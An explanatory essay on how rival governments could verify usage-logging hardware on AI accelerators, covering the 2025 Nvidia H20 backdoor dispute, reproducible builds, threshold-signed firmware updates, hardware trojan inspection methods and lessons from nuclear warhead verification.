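On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market. The US government had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It told Nvidia to explain the risk and submit supporting material. Such a summons isn't usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

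Nvidia denied having any backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., followed with a longer reply, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In that reply, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that built-in kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. He does not object to monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to use.

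Neither statement could settle the matter, because the regulator didn't name its experts and Nvidia's post gave customers no way to confirm the denial. Any material Nvidia submitted privately could reassure only the officials who read it.

The American government has since raised its own doubts about Nvidia. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know who at Nvidia had overseen compliance with the rules on exports to China. Nvidia's board had already taken direct charge of export compliance. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026) describes a wider debate over whether the United States does enough to keep advanced chips out of China. A usage log that only Nvidia could vouch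 for would probably satisfy neither China, which suspects the company of building in hidden controls, nor American officials, who suspect it of controlling its sales too loosely.

### From source code to the chip

Suppose the maker of the invented accelerator releases version 13 of its logger. Each government could check the release in the following ways without relying on the maker or the other government.

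| Step | What each government does | What remains unproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published source | Reads all of the logger's code | That chips run this code, and that reviewers noticed every flaw |
| Formal verification | Checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification | That the specification is right, and that the compiler and chip behave as the proof assumes |
| Reproducible build | Compiles the code on its own machines and compares the result with the release, bit for bit | That the compiler added nothing |
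| Attestation | Compares the hash of its own build with the hash the chip reports | That the chip's circuits and permanent boot code report the true hash |
| Public record | Confirms that everyone sees the same list of released versions | That a listed version is harmless |

Publishing a design doesn't rule out a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. One of them, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, was public, but the standard didn't show how its constants were chosen. Aarne and Petrie suggest that distrustful partners should have to justify each design choice to one another, so that any choice nobody can justify would stand out.

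A logger's specification could fit on a page or two. It might require that each total equal the difference between two counter readings multiplied by a published factor, that serial numbers rise by one, and that no command from the host can change the total. A proof checker tests every step of the proof that the firmware meets this specification. Because any government can run the checker, or write its own, nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof. But as with AMD's microcode check, a proof wouldn't reveal a mistake in the specification.

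Proofs of this kind are practical for small programs. The operating-system kernel seL4, which has roughly 10,000 lines of code, has had one since 2009. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on Nvidia's own small processors also appears to be formally verified. That doesn't help outsiders much, because they can't see the code and so can't check the proof.

Compiling the same source twice often produces two different files, since compilers may record the time, folder names or the order in which they read files. To make a build reproducible, developers specify the exact compiler and settings, replace the time with a fixed value and sort the files. They also store signatures separately from the code. If both governments then compile version 13 and get the hash 5e21, and the official release has the same hash, nobody changed the program between publishing the source and releasing it.

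The compiler could still insert a backdoor. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that would insert a backdoor into other programs and into new copies of itself, with no trace in any source code. To test for this, a government can use an independently written compiler to build the official compiler from source, then use the result to build the same source again. If the final file differs from the official compiler, either the build isn't reproducible or someone has tampered with it.

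The public record prevents a different fraud, in which the maker secretly signs a special version of the firmware for one customer. Verifiers can reject log entries from any unlisted version, but this doesn't protect the owner, since a version with a hidden shutdown function could shut down the chip without writing an entry. The chip itself should therefore refuse to start firmware that isn't in the record. If the record is stored as a tree of hashes, proving that one version is among a thousand takes only about ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The governments would have to compare the hash at the top of the tree regularly, in case the record's operator was showing them different lists.

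The owner may also worry that the log will leak secrets. The owner can read every field in an entry before passing it on, but many signature schemes include a random number, and a rigged logger could hide stolen data there. Schemes that allow only one valid signature for each message don't have this weakness.

### Who should sign updates?

On most devices the manufacturer alone signs new firmware. A government that controlled the manufacturer, or a thief with its key, could then install a false logger on any chip. A threshold scheme instead requires signatures from k of n parties. Blocking an update takes n − k + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. If two parties in a three-of-five scheme refuse, the other three can still sign.)

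| Signatures required out of five | Refusals needed to block an update | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | One party, or one stolen key, can install false firmware |
| 3 | 3 | Three allies can overrule the other two |
| 4 | 2 | Two parties can keep a flaw unpatched |
| 5 | 1 | One party, or one lost key, can block every update |

Who holds the five keys matters a great deal, because one government could approve any update by itself if it, its ally and a chipmaker under its control held three of them.

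Suppose instead that the five keys belong to government A, government B, a chipmaker in A's territory, and laboratories in two neutral countries. On Monday, researchers report a flaw in version 12 that lets the host lower the running total. By Wednesday, the chipmaker has published a fix, version 13, and all five parties have built it and got the same hash, 5e21. Government A, the chipmaker and one laboratory sign it. Government B refuses because it wants more time to study the patch, which changes the code that handles the host's commands.

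In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the chip hashes the new firmware and checks each signature against its list of authorised keys. It ignores repeated signatures from the same party and accepts the update once three different parties have validly signed. Version 13 can therefore run on every chip, but B can tell its operators not to install it. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient for a system that only reports how chips were used, because the attestation shows which version is running.

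Government A could respond by setting a deadline of, for example, 14 days, after which it would treat any interval logged by version 12 as if the chip had run at peak speed. That gives B two weeks to review a patch of perhaps a few hundred lines. If B finds a hidden function, it can publish the code for it and keep version 12, and the two sides can rely on re-runs and energy readings until someone writes a better patch. If B was exploiting the flaw, refusing to sign gains it only two weeks.

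If every update needed all five signatures, B could leave the flaw open on every chip in both countries. Aarne and Petrie still prefer unanimity among the major powers for firmware that restricts what chips may do, because some states might otherwise approve a rule that slows down chips used mainly by a rival. In their scheme, each update expires after a period such as three months. If the parties can't agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current update, so one state can't disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

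A logger can avoid most of this if it has no connection that lets it slow or stop the accelerator. A government outvoted on an update would then face much less danger, since a bad update could at worst falsify the log or leak data. This design would also answer the H20 complaint about remote shutdown, at least for the logger.

The parties might also try to rule out certain updates in advance, an idea that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* traces to David Dalrymple. He wanted rules that would, for example, prevent any later update from making devices report to the authorities. The paper concludes that key parts of his vision are probably infeasible for early versions. Petrie and Aarne add that if firmware contains a guaranteed version that nobody can revoke, nobody can force owners to patch a flaw in it.

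A hardware limit on how much data the logger can send out would be simpler. At 512 bytes every ten minutes, each logger could send about 27 MB a year. Even if an update turned 10,000 loggers into spying devices, they would need nearly four years to leak a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. The limit wouldn't protect a 32-byte encryption key, which would fit in one entry, so the logger should have no access to the owner's keys.

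### Does the chip match its published design?

All the software checks assume that the chip follows its published design. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. A trojan in the boot code's circuits could make the chip report the hash 5e21 while running different code. Another could make the counter skip every fifth instruction after it received a secret sequence of values. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to reveal this, because testers would have to hit on the sequence by chance.

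| Method | Demonstrated detail | Does it destroy the chip? | What it can confirm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electron microscope | Found every change on 40, 65 and 90 nm chips, but missed three at 28 nm | Yes | Individual logic cells |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | No, but demonstrated only on a tiny sample | Individual wires and transistors |
| Infrared with a modified camera | 1.1–1.9 micrometres per pixel | No | The size and position of large blocks |
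| Infrared laser microscope | Columns of memory on a 22 nm chip | No | The number of memory columns, but not individual cells |

In the most systematic test, described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, researchers compared electron microscope images of finished chips with the chips' design files. They couldn't add trojans to existing chips, so they altered the design files and looked for the differences. They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of logic cells. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million.

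Current accelerators are far denser. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre and belongs to the 5 nm generation, although the name no longer matches the size of any particular feature. X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs a three-dimensional image from scattered X-rays, can show such fine detail. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nm. But the X-rays came from the institute's Swiss Light Source, a machine the size of a building, and few such machines exist.

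*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) proposes a much cheaper method. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Huang shone infrared LEDs through the backs of chips and used ordinary digital cameras, without their infrared filters, to photograph the reflections from the lowest layer of wiring. The method works on chips already mounted on a circuit board, as long as the back of the silicon is exposed. On an accelerator, inspectors would first have to remove the heat sink.

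At Huang's best resolution of about 1.13 micrometres per pixel, one pixel would cover about 125 transistors on an H100. A block of 40,000 transistors, Petrie's estimate for a security block, would appear about 18 pixels wide. Inspectors could confirm that the block was there and roughly the right size, but not that it counted correctly.

Huang therefore combines imaging with self-tests. A trojan has to fake the right answers to a self-test, which takes extra circuitry. If the test mixes in enough data from the chip's normal operation, the trojan has to store so much that it becomes large enough to see. Huang estimates that a few bits of this data would be enough at 28 nm, and that smaller processes would need more. But an attacker can also make a trojan without extra circuitry by changing a transistor's doping, the small amounts of other elements that control how it conducts. Electron microscopes,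 X-ray ptychography and infrared cameras would generally miss this. A doping change in the random-number source, for example, might make the logger's keys guessable.

*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026), a post on Huang's blog, applies infrared inspection to a newer chip, the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm microcontroller with a mostly open design. Its package makes infrared inspection easy, according to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*. Images from a laser microscope showed every memory block and the number of columns in each. An attacker could hide several kilobytes of memory in a chip that nobody inspects. Huang thinks a determined attacker inside the factory might still get a few dozen bytes past inspection, enough for a copy of a key. Inspectors could examine anything suspicious with an electron microscope, but this would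 destroy that chip.

Making a chip easier to inspect can also make it easier for its owner to tamper with. Huang designed the method for people who want to check their own chips and hold their own keys, but the owner of a logged accelerator may want to cheat. A clear view through the back of the chip would help that owner aim a laser at the logger. An opaque shield would block the laser but also the inspectors' camera. Inspectors could image chips at the factory before workers add the shield, but would then have to rely on seals to show that nobody had altered the chips later.

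### Making the logger easier to inspect

Designers could put most of the logger on a separate chiplet made with an older process, such as 40 nm, where the Bochum team found every change. Petrie's security block has about 9,000 logic gates. At the team's false-alarm rate of roughly one in 3,000 gates, checking a block that size would produce about three false alarms, and checking a logger ten times larger would produce about 30. Inspectors could examine each one by hand. The counter would still have to be on the accelerator's die, with a small circuit to authenticate its readings.

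Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user sets after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne point out that its regular structure may be easier to check for physical changes. The parties could also load different versions of the same logic onto different chips, so a trojan's designer couldn't know where the important circuits would be. But the FPGA's configuration would need the same protection as firmware.

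If the two blocs can't agree on one design, each could supply its own security processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring the two processors' outputs to match, so that a backdoor in one isn't enough to falsify the result. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as the blocs didn't collude. For a usage log, both processors would read the same counter and sign the same entry. A mismatch would show that something was wrong, but not which processor was at fault. One bloc could therefore spoil the other's log by deliberately reporting the wrong number. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and accepting the answer that two of them give. Neither scheme would detect a wrong reading from the shared counter, because every processor would receive the same reading.

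Factories also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose placing representatives of each major bloc on site, sending chips to randomly chosen test laboratories, and giving customers a random selection of finished devices so that anyone who produced an altered batch couldn't arrange to buy it. Inspectors would thoroughly test about one device in 1,000 and image at least some of those in detail. Aarne and Petrie calculate that this gives a 63% chance of sampling at least one altered device if there are 1,000 of them, and an over 99% chance if there are 5,000.

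### The precedent of warhead inspections

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Inspectors can measure a nuclear warhead's radiation to confirm that it is genuine, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. A device called an information barrier therefore analyses the measurement and shows inspectors only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The host country fears that the device will leak secrets, while the inspectors fear that it will show green for a fake.

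Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 on how to verify that nuclear warheads have been dismantled. In their first exercise, Norway played a country with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspecting country. They also developed an information barrier together, so neither had to accept a sealed box designed by the other. With several identical units, the parties can choose at random which one to use for the measurement and which to take apart, so someone who hid a switch in a unit couldn't know in advance whether it would be taken apart.

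*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype system for inspecting warheads, built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The 6502 has only about 3,500 transistors, with features of about 8 micrometres, so its circuits are visible under an ordinary microscope. The makers of old 6502s also had no reason to hide a backdoor for warhead inspections, because nobody expected the chips to be used in them.

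A 6502 could easily handle a usage logger's arithmetic, which is just adding a few long numbers every ten minutes. But it would be slow at signing and has no protection against voltage faults or power analysis. It also couldn't count a GPU's operations directly, because the GPU's circuits run more than a thousand times faster.

The comparison with warheads has other limits. Both sides can guard an information barrier throughout a short inspection, whereas an accelerator spends years in its owner's building. An information barrier gives one simple answer per measurement, while a usage log reveals how a company's work changes from hour to hour. Random selection also means letting the other side take some units apart, and a government that restricts exports of its best accelerators may not want to hand any to a rival. It would lose little by sharing a separate logging chip made with an older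 process.

Ansari compares the right standard for AI hardware to that of International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which are meant to detect cheating rather than make it impossible. Joint design and random selection suit that goal well, even if no inspection could rule out every trojan.

### How much should the maker publish?

Chipmakers have legitimate reasons to keep their designs secret. Publishing a GPU's complete firmware and layout would help competitors and make the code easier to search for flaws. Secrecy is also common in physical security. Petrie and Aarne mention that IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the highest rating under an American standard for cryptographic hardware, but that little is publicly known about how those devices resist tampering.

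Secrecy is a poor basis for a treaty, however, because a rival government can't distinguish a closed design with a backdoor from one without. Aarne and Petrie also warn that commercial chipmakers rush their products to market and that buyers can't easily judge a chip's security. The Clipper Chip is a warning about secrecy as well as backdoors, because most outside experts couldn't examine its classified encryption method.

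A chipmaker could show its source code to selected governments in a secure room. That would protect more of its secrets than publishing the code, but those governments would need to build the code on machines they trusted, and governments without access would have to trust the ones that had it. This might be a reasonable compromise for the accelerator's main firmware, which is too large and valuable to publish. The logger is small and contains no important trade secrets, so the chipmaker can publish all of it.

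The counter is harder to open to inspection because its wires run into the tensor cores, whose design is valuable. The maker could publish the counter circuit and let a few inspectors from each bloc examine the surrounding layout under a confidentiality agreement. The parties might also keep the physical defences confidential among themselves, because these are much harder to prove correct than software and more likely to have weaknesses that a chip's owner could exploit.

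Inspectors should keep some of their test plans secret. If a chipmaker knew which test programs they would run or which corner of the die they would image, it could design a trojan to evade those checks. Each government could publish a hash of its chosen tests before the inspection and reveal the tests afterward, so that the other side could confirm that nobody had changed them to get a particular result.
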